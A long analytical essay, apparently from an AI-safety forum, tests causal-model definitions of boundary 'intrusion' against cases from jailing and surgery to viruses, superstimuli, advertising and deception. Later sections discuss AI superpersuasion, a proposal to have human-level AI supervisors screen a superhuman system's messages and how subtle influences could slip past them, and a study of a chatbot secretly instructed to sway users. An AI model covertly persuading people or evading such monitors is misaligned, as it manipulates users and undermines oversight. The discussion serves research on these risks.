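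The most defensible approach is probably to measure the confinement with a fixed model of a typical person and use a test of actual causation to decide whose acts produced it. This would count both jailers as intruders, but not the person who brings lunch or the one who opens the door. It would usually count the second builder too, contrary to Dalrymple's verdict. Somebody would still have to decide what a typical person should be able to do.

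### The contented prisoner

Political philosophers have long worried about definitions of freedom that let a captive become free without leaving the cell. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin argues against defining freedom as the ability to do what one wishes. Under that definition, someone who could do almost nothing they wished would "need only contract or extinguish" those wishes to become free, and a tyrant who conditioned his subjects to love the life he had designed for them would have liberated them. Berlin thinks the tyrant would have created the opposite of political freedom, and he compares giving up one's desires to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off.

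Dalrymple's definition avoids this objection as long as we test the model with interventions, as with Locke's man in the locked room. The prisoner would fail to get out if he tried, even if he is content.

But the objection returns if the modeller refits the model. A tyrant can then hold people until confinement counts as normal for them, without changing their wishes. The modeller lowers the standard of normal life to match what the prisoner can get, much as Berlin's prisoner lowers his own desires. In one way refitting is worse, because a prisoner can refuse to lower his desires but can't prevent refitting by resisting, since every failed escape is further evidence that he normally stays inside.

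Dowding and van Hees (2007), in *Counterfactual Success and Negative Freedom*, describe a similar difficulty in theories of negative freedom (freedom from obstacles). Recent theories avoid Berlin's problem by leaving preferences out of the definition, but Dowding and van Hees argue that this leads to counter-intuitive results of its own.

In a 2011 article on Berlin, the philosopher Philip Pettit extends the argument. He reads Berlin as showing that a free person must have every door open, including the ones they don't want to use, because otherwise they could become free by adapting their wishes. Pettit then imagines that a doorkeeper controls the doors. If it were enough for the doorkeeper to leave them open, a prisoner could become free by flattering him, which seems just as absurd. Pettit concludes, as Berlin did not, that freedom also requires that nobody have the power to close the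 doors at will.

Pettit's case is harder for Dalrymple's definition than Berlin's case is. Suppose a jailer has grown fond of his prisoner and unlocks the door whenever she asks. She gets out on 95% of her attempts, so there is no excess error even if we intervene on her choice to leave. The error appears only if we also intervene on the jailer's mood. The modeller could add that intervention to the test, but the test would then find the same error for nearly everyone, because nearly everyone lives or works with somebody who could choose to lock them in.

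## Gifts, surgery and viruses: entries that help and entries that harm

A wall affects what a person can reach, whereas food, medicine and germs enter the body from outside, and people need some of them to live. A definition of intrusion therefore has to permit some entries, without relying on which ones the person wants.

### Free food and the power to refuse it

The mildest of the seven cases put to Lakin was giving someone free food they would have bought anyway. In the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Dalrymple answered that this is probably not an intrusion if the food lies within the operating conditions and the person has "the typical amount of control" over whether to accept it.

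Prediction error does not establish whether the second condition holds. A contractor once repaired the philosopher David Hume's house without his consent and charged him for the work. The repairs changed Hume's surroundings, and he learned of them through his senses. A model of what he perceived, believed and did would have been as accurate as before, so the excess error is zero. But he had no control over whether to accept the repairs.

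A modeller can add that control by hand, by counting the state of the house as something Hume controls and giving a 0.95 chance that a refused gift stays refused. If we then set his choice to "refuse", the repairs happen anyway, and the excess error is 4.3 bits. But the same model also counts a council that adds fluoride to the tap water as an intruder. With Dalrymple's qualifier "typical", the council would not be an intruder, because people do not typically control what is in their tap water. But what people can typically refuse depends on law and custom, as does the list of places they can normally reach.

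### Gold bricks from a balloon

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, course notes from 2012, describes a gift that injures its recipient. Wealthy wants to give away some of his money but can only do so by dropping gold bricks from a hot air balloon. One of them hits Unlucky and breaks his arm. If it had missed, he would not have got the gold. Shiffrin, a philosopher, thinks Unlucky is entitled to seek damages.

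Dalrymple's definition handles the gold brick case rather well. The broken arm counts as damage, and the gold cannot offset it because a measure of intrusion doesn't count benefits. People who find a gold brick at their feet can leave it there, so they suffer no intrusion even though they never asked for it.

Shiffrin contrasts Wealthy with a rescuer who breaks a drowning person's arm while pulling them out of the water. In Shiffrin's view, we may generally cause a lesser harm to prevent a greater one, but not to provide a pure benefit. We may burn a man's arm to save his face from burning, but it is much less clear that we may burn his arm to make his face extremely attractive. Dalrymple's baseline draws a similar line. Without the rescuer, water would have entered the drowning person's lungs, which is a much bigger breach than a broken arm, so the rescue lowers the excess error. Wealthy's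 gold prevents no breach, so it doesn't lower the excess error. The definition reproduces a fairly subtle moral distinction without mentioning anyone's wishes, but only because drowning is itself an influence from outside.

The course notes raise objections to Shiffrin's reading. Wealthy risked killing someone, which is wrong even if nobody gets hurt, and the case may be less clear without that risk. The rescued swimmer would also have agreed to the broken arm, whereas Unlucky might not have agreed to his. Shiffrin replies that the difference between preventing harm and providing benefits would remain even if both were equally likely to consent. The notes question this reply, which is hard to test because we can't easily imagine the two cases with consent equally likely.

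Shiffrin also holds that Unlucky may seek damages even if the risk of hitting anyone was very low. Dalrymple's measure supports this conclusion only if we apply it after the brick has landed. Suppose the model puts a person's chance of breaking an arm that afternoon at one in a billion, and the balloon raises the actual chance to one in a million. The excess error, averaged over the possible outcomes, is about 0.00001 bits, so a system that used this average to vet plans in advance would allow the flight.

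### How much wine, and how much breath

A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asked which toxins, and how much of them, a person can give someone else before it counts as a violation. The commenter gave the examples of exhaled carbon dioxide, a little ethanol and a lot of ethanol, and doubted that any single rule would cover them all.

When the person watching the lamp is sober, their belief matches what they see with probability 0.9. If a glass of wine lowers this to 0.88, the average excess error is 0.003 bits. If an evening's drinking lowers it to 0.6, the excess is 0.45 bits. For small effects, the excess grows roughly with the square of the effect, so a friend's breath adds almost nothing. That seems right, and a score that rises with the dose is more useful than a yes-or-no rule, although someone still has to decide how many bits are too many.

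Small doses can also add up. Suppose ten friends each pour the person one glass, and each considers only the effect of that glass. Their ten scores total 0.03 bits. But if every glass lowers the probability by the same amount, it falls to 0.7 by the end of the evening, and the excess is 0.22 bits.

The wine acts on the brain the same way whether the person asked for it or a host slipped it into their fruit juice, so the excess is the same in both cases. Only Dalrymple's added condition, about whether the person controls accepting the wine, distinguishes the two cases.

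### Surgery and boundary protocols

During an operation to remove a tumour, a surgeon cuts through the patient's skin and an anaesthetist makes her unconscious. Both proposals count this as a large breach. The baseline that excused the rescuer does not excuse the surgeon, because the tumour grew inside the patient's boundary. Its effects on her are not an outside influence, so they add nothing to the excess error. The definition therefore counts the cut in full, without subtracting the benefit of removing the tumour.

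Dalrymple recognised this problem in the dialogue with Lakin, where he used the removal of a tumour to explain why the project needs "boundary protocols", Critch's idea of a procedure for people to open their boundaries to one another. Without such protocols, he wrote, the patient and surgeon could not stop "an overzealous boundary-protector" from keeping the blade out. He thought Critch's full vision would be strictly superior to his own if it worked out, but he did not see how to fill in the mathematics. *Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution*, a forum post from the same month, says Critch had explained the idea in conversation but had not written about it online.

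Critch's 2022 posts sketch an example in which two paramecia (single-celled organisms), Alex and Bailey, exchange DNA. Alex's decision rule leads Alex to open up. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule running, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. Critch also speculates that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard protocols for respecting boundaries. Critch thinks there is a theorem here, but the posts do not state one.

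The sketch has trouble with coercion. A decision rule only describes what a system does next. A shopkeeper who opens the till at gunpoint is still following his decision rule, which the robber has left intact, so the robbery is not a violation by the test for paramecia.

Anaesthesia raises the opposite problem. The patient agreed to the operation, but her decision rule stops running for two hours, so she can't change her mind halfway through. The operation is permissible because of a decision she made days earlier, which the test does not include.

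Asking what would have happened if each person had refused does not repair the test, because both refusals could have led to death. The robber would have shot the shopkeeper. The surgeon would have let the patient go home, but the patient might then have died of the tumour. The difference is that only the robber created the danger. A protocol would have to treat his threat as a wrong in itself, even though it reached the shopkeeper through his eyes and ears.

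*Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution* separates breaches that a boundary survives from those that destroy an agent's capacity to be sovereign. Surgery is the first kind, since the patient wakes up and takes charge of her life again. Euthanasia is the second kind, even when the patient has repeatedly asked for it. The commenter who asked about ethanol also asked whether a boundary based on the continuation of life would make every case of euthanasia a violation. If permission can excuse a breach, a protocol has to specify whether it can excuse one that ends the person's ability to give or withdraw permission.

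### A virus and a nutrient at the same door

A commenter on Lakin's post asked whether a virus that infects a cell violates its boundary. Cells often let viruses in, so the virus doesn't have to break through the membrane. Cells let nutrients in too, and the commenter could not say how the two cases differed "as long as we're not allowed to refer to preferences".

Some South American haemorrhagic fevers show how similar helpful and harmful entries can be. Hickerson, Daniels-Wells and colleagues (2022), in *Host receptor-targeted therapeutic approach to counter pathogenic New World mammarenavirus infections*, studied five viruses that can kill up to 35% of untreated patients. All five enter human cells through transferrin receptor 1, a protein that cells use to take in iron. The iron arrives attached to a carrier, transferrin. When transferrin binds to the receptor, the cell draws both inside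 and delivers them to an acidic compartment. According to *Human Hemorrhagic Fever Causing Arenaviruses*, at least three virus families use this receptor and enter by a similar strategy. A diet low in iron can make cells produce more of the receptor, and researchers suspect that this worsens the disease.

Critch's measure does not distinguish the iron from the virus. Both arrive by the permitted route if whatever is attached to the receptor belongs to the cell's perceptions, and both bypass perception if it belongs to the environment. The virus brings in more information than the iron because it carries genes, but the paramecia also exchange genes, and Critch exempts them. The decision rule does not help either, because the cell itself lets in both the iron and the virus.

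The viruses and transferrin attach to the receptor at different sites. But ferritin, a protein that stores iron, binds in the same region as the viruses, and cells take it in too. A modeller who counted transferrin's site as a proper entrance and the viruses' site as a gap in the boundary would therefore be sorting the sites by what causes disease.

Dalrymple's definition does better because it depends on what happens after entry. A model of a healthy cell predicts that after taking something in through this receptor, the cell will have more iron and carry on as before. An infected cell makes copies of the virus instead. An augmented model with an arrow from the virus to the cell's later behaviour would predict the copying, so the infection produces excess error and the iron does not. The definition therefore classifies both cases correctly without referring to what is good for the cell.

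However, it has detected only that the virus is unusual. Some gene therapies use a modified virus to deliver a working copy of a faulty gene, and the repaired cell also departs from the model. We could distinguish the therapy from the infection by asking which helps the cell survive, but that brings back the question of what is good for the cell.

Hickerson and colleagues tested an antibody that binds the receptor at the site the viruses use and leaves transferrin's site free. They infected mice that carried the human receptor and treated them an hour later. Six of the eight mice given one version of the antibody survived, while all eight given a control antibody died. The antibody also partly reduces ferritin uptake, so it would count as a small intrusion in an animal never exposed to the virus. In an infected animal, it prevents a much larger intrusion, as the rescuer did.

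### Error without a sign

Prediction error rises whenever someone departs from a model, whether the change helps or harms them. An anaesthetised patient stops responding to voices, and a man who recovers from a long depression no longer fits the model of him as an invalid. Children also outgrow any model of them, but the baseline removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as ordinary growth. If a doctor treats a disorder that had stunted a child, however, the baseline removes none of the growth that follows, because the treatment caused it.

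*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the rest. With either treatment, 80% survive. The table also includes a poison that kills 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. The bounded model has no arrow from drugs to survival, so it always predicts that half will survive.

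| Act | Patients who survive | Average excess error in bits | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.28 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.28 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Poison | 20% | 0.28 | 0.3 | 0 |

The poison has the same excess error as either treatment, so by that measure it is equally intrusive. The last two columns use the definitions from *Counterfactual harm*, which compare each patient's outcome with the outcome under a default action, here no treatment. Harm is the share of patients who die but would otherwise have lived, and benefit is the share who live but would otherwise have died. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer the first because it never kills a patient who would have recovered.

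These definitions distinguish harm from benefit using a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is, which Richens and colleagues take from the person's own preferences. Beckers and colleagues also use utilities, but count an outcome as harm only if it falls below a default level. In one of their examples, Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them. In another, he considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. The two cases have the same causal structure and can have the same utilities. Beckers and colleagues conclude that Batman harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but does not harm Robin, who had no reason to expect golf clubs. They allow utilities other than the affected person's own, such as the parent's when a parent refuses a child ice cream, but the utilities still have to reflect somebody's judgement of what is good.

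Adding utilities creates new problems. A critique with almost the same title, *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), points out that when outcomes are more varied than life or death, we often cannot tell whether a treatment does more good than harm without assumptions that no experiment could test. It also uses a tuberculosis example to show that comparing treatments in pairs can produce a circular ranking. In a simpler, invented example, three equally common kinds of patient live for different numbers of years on each of three drugs.

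| Kind of patient | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| second | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| third | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Two-thirds of patients do worse on drug B than on drug A, two-thirds do worse on C than on B, and two-thirds do worse on A than on C. If harming most patients makes a drug the worse choice, each of the three is a worse choice than one of the others.

We could try to distinguish help from harm without utilities by always using a model of a typical healthy person. Illness would then raise the error, and recovery would lower it. This works for medicine that restores people to normal. But a drug that gave someone an exceptional memory would raise the error just as a drug that damaged their memory would.

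### Guests, trespassers and the record

A dinner guest and a trespasser can stand in the same kitchen eating the same bread. They differ because the owner invited the guest last week, and that brief act changes what the guest may do for the whole evening. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, Hurd (2009) finds it remarkable that "with but a nod" we can remove long-standing restrictions on what other people may do.

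Past events usually leave traces that a model of the present could include, such as the host's memory of the invitation or a message on her phone. But a host with dementia may forget that she invited someone, and a confidence trickster may forge a message and persuade her that she sent it. If the forgery is good enough, nothing in a model of the present distinguishes the trickster from an invited guest.

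Two authors on an AI forum reached the same problem by way of ownership. In Locke's theory of property, the rightful owner of a house depends on its history, and not just on who has the keys now. One of the authors proposed separating two kinds of abstraction:

- Causal abstraction groups together different things that have similar causes and effects, as "high HDL" groups together many arrangements of molecules.
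- Protocol abstraction adds new variables that follow made-up rules, mainly to help people coordinate. For example, a rule might make the buyer the owner once both parties have signed.

The author described the variables of a protocol abstraction as "epiphenomenal", meaning they have no effects of their own. People can still appeal to them as facts when somebody lies. For example, if a thief forges the deeds to a house and fools everyone, the thief still isn't the rightful owner.

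This explains why we cannot detect consent from prediction error. Once a model includes everyone's memories and documents, adding a variable for who was really invited improves none of its predictions. Someone who chose variables only for predictive accuracy would therefore leave out the one that distinguishes a guest from a trespasser.

The other author worried about an AI system that learns what ownership means from how people keep track of it. The system might conclude that we care about whose name is in the records, and then do bizarre things when asked to protect property, such as settling a dispute by editing the land registry. The author who drew the distinction had some ideas about how agents should reason with causal abstractions, but had not thought much about protocol abstractions.

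A modeller can put the history into the model by keeping a record. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which is about robots that pass tasks to one another, represents a person's consent as a list of six items: the person, the permitted actions, the places or parts of the body, the start and end times, any exclusions, and whether the recipient may pass the permission on. The last item is "no" unless the person says otherwise. For a knee operation, the record might permit one surgeon to cut the left knee on Tuesday morning. An incision in the right knee would then be a violation, although it produces the same excess error as the permitted incision in the left.

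The list does not show whether the patient understood what she was agreeing to, or whether somebody threatened her. It also needs rules about who may change it. A commenter on the dialogue with Dalrymple suggested using boundaries that the law already protects, which vary with local custom and legislation. Courts, hospitals and land registries keep many of the necessary records. But a definition that relied on them would no longer be based only on causes and effects.

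## Superstimuli, advertising and persuasion

A virus has to enter the body, but an advertisement, an insult or a very loud noise reaches people only through their eyes and ears, and both proposals permit influence by that route. Infiltration by Critch's measure is therefore zero for all three, as it was for the concrete around the house. This is true even if the noise deafens someone, because the pressure on their eardrums counts as perception.

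### Distraction and the airhorn

Dalrymple's definition separates a deafening noise from a remark. Suppose a model gives a person a 0.98 chance of hearing any word said to them. After a stranger lets off an airhorn beside their ear, they hear only one word in ten. If the augmented model has an arrow from the airhorn to their later hearing, the excess error averages 4.6 bits a word. A remark that makes someone look up from a book adds no excess error, because any reasonable model predicts that people look up when spoken to. This is true even if the person is sitting an important exam and fails because of the remark.

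In the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Lakin focused more on who should prevent distraction than on whether it counts. For most everyday cases, Lakin advised becoming less distractible, because other people's boundaries are hard to know and anyone who could simply announce their own could use them to take advantage of everybody else. Lakin made an exception for blowing an airhorn in someone's ear, where society has agreed to blame the person who blows it. But this makes the answer to who should prevent distraction depend on a convention, and Critch had wanted boundaries that didn't depend on one.

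### Gull chicks and the striped rod

Dalrymple also counts "certain kinds of superstimuli" as intrusions, because they exceed the operating conditions of perception. A superstimulus is an artificial object that draws a stronger response than the natural object it stands in for. In the standard example, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed herring gull chicks a series of model heads and bills and counted their pecks. Hungry chicks peck at the red spot near the tip of a parent's yellow bill. In 1950, Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near the end than at a parent's bill. Because of this result, *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks* (Hailman, 1962) included a very long, thin bill in a similar series for that species.

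Textbooks simplify Tinbergen's work on the colour of the spot. In his original data, chicks preferred a black spot to a red one, and his own later accounts gradually simplified this. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009). According to a news report quoted in the online journal *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, they also found that black was more attractive. But when they showed each colour equally often, which Tinbergen had not done, the chicks tended to peck more at red, so the preference for black was probably a product of the original procedure.

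Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends did similar work on eggs. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* describes how he made about two hundred fake eggs, including square and giant ones, and swapped them for real eggs in a gull colony. Size and shape mattered to the gulls, but colour and pattern mattered little. An animal that responds to only a few features of an object is easy to fool, because someone can exaggerate one of those features and leave out the rest.

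To see whether the striped rod exceeds a chick's operating conditions, suppose a simple model has a variable for "sees a bill" and predicts a 50% chance that a chick who sees one will peck within a second. The rod counts as a bill, but the chick pecks at it 80% of the time. An augmented model with an arrow from the rod to the pecking predicts the 80% rate correctly, so the simple model's excess error averages 0.28 bits.

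The excess disappears if the modeller describes what the chick sees in more detail. A model with variables for the length and redness of the bill could learn how chicks respond to rods, and so need no extra arrow. It might also predict that response without data on rods. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* found that the size of the spot, within its natural range, strongly affects how hard chicks beg, and a modeller could extend that trend to a spot larger than any real one. A superstimulus therefore counts as an intrusion only if the model describes perception crudely, or if the modeller fitted the model only to natural objects.

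### Unusual inputs and unusual effects

The rod is an unusual thing for a chick to see, and it has an unusual effect. These two properties can come apart.

| | Ordinary effect | Extraordinary effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary input** | a remark about the weather | a plain message chosen because it will make this reader give away her savings |
| **Unusual input** | a first sight of the sea | an airhorn beside the ear |

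If "operating conditions" means the range of typical inputs, the definition gives a false positive when someone who grew up far inland first sees the sea, because they have never perceived anything like it. It also fails to flag the message, which looks like any other.

The message is dangerous because of how someone chose it, and nothing in its wording needs to be odd. Suppose a swindler's software writes a million short appeals for money, each of which could have come from an ordinary charity, and predicts how strongly each would affect a particular widow. If the effects follow a bell curve, the strongest will be almost five standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average.

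Judging by the effect corrects both errors. If a model gives the widow a 2% chance of sending money after an appeal, and this appeal raises the actual chance to 80%, the excess error averages 3.8 bits. The sea produces no excess error as long as the visitor keeps behaving normally. But someone who hears an ordinary sermon and joins a monastery also departs sharply from the model, and few people would say that the preacher had intruded. A test of effects is also harder to apply in advance, because a system checking its own message has to predict what the message will do.

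Versions of both errors occur in image recognition. In a classical adversarial example, someone changes an image very slightly and the software gives it a different label. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies the opposite case, in which a large change leaves the label unchanged. It is an open question whether making software robust to the small changes also protects it against the large ones.

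### Small changes to pictures

Adversarial examples matter here because they may also work on people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) altered photographs to make neural networks misclassify them. In their main experiments, participants looked at two altered copies of the same photograph for as long as they liked. For example, one copy of a photograph of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different category, and participants would choose the copy that looked more like a cat.

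The smallest alterations changed each pixel by at most 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, which most people would take for noise if they noticed it at all. Participants still picked the copy that the alteration favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. About 390 people took part in each experiment, enough to make the difference reliable. A neural network that was not used to design the alterations picked the favoured copy 85% of the time.

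This effect is real but very small. A model that predicts an even split has about 0.001 bits of excess error per choice if the true split is 52% to 48%. The task also forced people to answer a question to which the photograph gave no sensible answer. When participants only had to name what was in a single altered image, they made few mistakes, even with alterations eight times as large. An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, had found that agreement between people and networks on various adversarial images fell almost to chance after controlling for details such as which answers were offered. Veerabadran and colleagues used subtler images and stricter controls than that study, but they did not test whether such alterations can affect more important judgements, such as how trustworthy a politician looks.

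Larger alterations can affect people's perception much more if they come from a better model of human vision. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) generated alterations using networks trained to resist adversarial examples. At the largest size reported, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. These alterations were still much smaller than the typical difference between two natural photographs, though not necessarily invisible.

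In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from small groups of neurons in a high-level visual area of three macaques. They used a day's recordings to fit a model of each group. Overnight, they used the models to alter new photographs in ways predicted to excite one chosen recording site without affecting the others, and they showed the monkeys the altered photographs the next day. One site had fired 54 to 294 times a second in response to ordinary photographs, and it averaged 514 in response to the altered ones. Activity at the other sites changed little, and the alterations were barely visible to people.

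Gaziv and colleagues describe such responses as exceeding a site's "natural operating range", which is almost Dalrymple's phrase. But they measured neurons and have not yet tested what the monkeys perceived. They suggest that many different patterns of activity may go with much the same experience. In that case, a model of beliefs and actions would still predict the monkey well, with zero excess error, even while its neurons fired at almost twice their normal maximum. Whether this counts as an intrusion therefore depends on the level of description chosen.

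### Advertising and the bad trade

Two of the seven cases put to Lakin concern a bad trade. In the first, someone offers the trade to a person who will accept because they have just seen another party's advertisement. Dalrymple answered "definitely not", because the person making the offer exploits a tendency without having corrupted it. In the second, the person making the offer also shows the advertisement. Dalrymple answered "maybe", because the answer depends on whether a model of typical human interactions predicts the advertisement's effect.

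A model of people who see advertisements every day will already predict the effects of most advertisements. Suppose an advertisement for a ruinously expensive loan raises the share of viewers who take one from 1% to 3%. The model already predicts 3%, so the excess over the prediction is zero, although the advertiser has tripled the number of ruined borrowers. Dalrymple conceded this. He wrote that unprecedented superstimuli would count, but that the patterns already familiar from advertising, which would not count, are "pretty bad", and he called this a weak point of the whole concept.

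A model of people who had never seen an advertisement would not help much. It predicts that 1% of viewers will borrow, but a rise to 3% produces only 0.02 bits of excess error per viewer. The harm comes from what the borrowers agreed to, but prediction error measures only how surprising it was that they agreed.

"Definitely not" is also too strong an answer for the first case. Suppose the earlier advertisement was an unprecedented superstimulus, after which viewers accept a certain bad trade 90% of the time instead of 5%. Viewers behave normally until someone offers them the trade. If we count only errors about what happens, the offer causes 3.4 bits of excess error, and the opportunist who makes it is the intruder. If we also count errors about what viewers would do under interventions, the error appears as soon as they see the advertisement. The advertiser is then the intruder, and the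 opportunist adds no error, despite knowingly profiting from the advertisement's effect.

### Forbidding messages

Because of this weakness, Dalrymple suggested two additional criteria to prevent psychological harm, including "superpersuasion". The simpler one bars autonomous superhuman AI systems from communicating with people at all. AI supervisors of roughly human ability, running in isolation, would examine each action such a system proposed and reject it if they could interpret it as a message with any substantial meaning.

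This ban avoids having to tell good messages from bad ones, but it would also stop a system from warning people that a bridge was about to collapse. The supervisors might also miss influences that carry no meaning. Alterations like those Gaziv and colleagues made would look like faint noise to them. One commenter replied that the ban was probably not realistic, because countries already use such systems as weapons in economic warfare and advertisers have a direct incentive to break the rule. The ban would certainly require a very different industry, because conversation is one of the main things AI companies now sell.

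### Mariven's criterion for deception

Dalrymple's other suggestion was a test that the writer Mariven had proposed in *A criterion for deception*. Mariven wanted to cover statements that are literally true but misleading, without having to ask what the speaker intended. Alice deceives Bob with a statement if she expects it to make him more surprised to learn the truth as she understands it. In symbols, s is the statement, ω is the true state of the world, and S is Bob's surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability he gave to that state:

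E[ S(ω | s) ] > E[ S(ω) ]

The E stands for the average according to Alice's own beliefs, both about the world and about Bob.

For example, suppose Alice is selling a car and is 90% sure that its gearbox is failing. Bob thinks the chance is 50%, so he would have 1 bit of surprise either way. Alice mentions, truthfully, that she drove the car across the country last month, and expects this to lower Bob's estimate to 20%. His expected surprise, calculated using Alice's 90% estimate, rises to 2.1 bits, so she has deceived him.

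Mariven first tried defining a statement as deceptive if it moves Bob's view further from Alice's. This definition goes wrong when Bob knows more than Alice. A patient who describes strange symptoms to a cardiologist expects the cardiologist to become confident of a diagnosis the patient has never considered. Their views move apart, but the cardiologist gets closer to the truth. The definition in terms of surprise correctly doesn't count this as deception.

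The criterion's drawback is that we need to know what people believe. Dalrymple noted that it requires treating mental states as beliefs about the world, which he thought was not fully accurate scientifically. Rival definitions also require knowing what people believe. Thormann (2026) quotes two of them. Under the first, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move people away from the beliefs they would endorse in nearly ideal conditions. The second requires that false beliefs serve the deceiver's goals. We could define belief by behaviour, so that someone believes a lamp is on if they act as they would if they knew it was on. But people often act inconsistently, so a modeller would have to decide which actions reveal the belief.

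The formula requires the speaker to have beliefs too. A system that had learned only which sentences lead to sales, with no model of what buyers think, would have no expectations to put into it. The essay *Maybe lying can't exist* avoids this requirement by defining deception as a signal that some process, such as evolution, has optimised to make its receivers predict wrongly. This definition suits Dalrymple's project better because it concerns prediction and assumes no minds.

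None of these definitions covers manipulation that leaves people well informed. A striped rod gives a chick no false information about rods. The loan advertisement may show the interest rate in large type, and a flatterer may believe every compliment. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), the political scientist Felix Simon instead distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses this by deceiving them. Replacing "deceiving" with any influence that people cannot inspect would cover the rod, but we would then need to explain what it means to inspect a reason.

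### How far AI persuasion exceeds human persuasion

When Dalrymple wrote in January 2024, superpersuasion was mostly a prediction. There is now good evidence that AI systems persuade better than people do, at least in typed conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading language models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI also outperformed people who are unusually good at persuading.

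Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved participants' views, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
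|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, prepared for weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the result in the last row, they had also practised against the AI that beat them. No individual in the first two studies did better than the average AI. In a separate study of 2,888 people, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence, compared with 21.3 pence for AI.

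Whether this takes people outside their operating conditions again depends on the model's variables. If the model describes only the speaker and the topic, and was fitted to human persuaders, AI falls outside the data it was fitted to. The AI systems replied with about 294 words in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, for people and AI alike. After they adjusted for this number, AI had no clear advantage. When they limited some AI systems to human speed and length, those systems did exactly as well as the coached debaters. A model that included the number of claims would therefore have predicted AI's success fairly well, even if it had been fitted only to human conversations.

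The size of the effect supports the same conclusion. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. If the human rates are the prediction, the excess is 0.06 to 0.20 bits, far below the 3.3 bits for the drug that forces a belief about an unlit lamp. Five to ten months later, the shift produced by AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by human persuaders was no longer detectable.

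This looks like strong influence within the normal range, but it isn't proof, because an average can hide a few people whose judgement failed completely. A direct test would be an intervention, like switching off the lamp to see whether the drugged person notices. After the conversation, researchers could offer participants a good argument for the other side and see whether it moved them as much as it moves other people. Hackenburg and colleagues did not do this. They did find, worryingly, that participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and that the two kinds were about equally persuasive. Human persuaders can exploit this weakness too, so it is already part of the normal range, like the effects of advertising.

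People may also resist persuasion less when it comes from a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant argued with a language model, but some thought it was another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They apparently saw little point in trying to convince something whose opinions were fixed. A causal model that left out who people think they are talking to would not capture this difference, since the words reach them in the same way in both cases.

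People were paid in all these experiments to discuss a set topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

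Eight weeks of covert arguments moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could be due to chance. The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up the subject. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and never with 40% of its users. Users who gave it more chances heard more arguments but were no more persuaded, probably because a passing mention is much weaker than a long discussion. They also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it.

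Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions mild, and a company willing to retrain its model might achieve more. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for evidence of superhuman persuasion in the real world and found none.

Dalrymple's definition is least able to detect influence like the covert chatbot's, because both the messages and their effects were close to ordinary. If the chatbot does move 1 voter in 100 on a question that divides the public evenly, the excess error is about 0.0003 bits per voter, which any practical rule would ignore. But Velez and colleagues point out that an effect of this size could matter in a close election, and a company with a hundred million users could produce it with one change to its chatbot's instructions.

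## Starvation, withheld cures and harm done elsewhere

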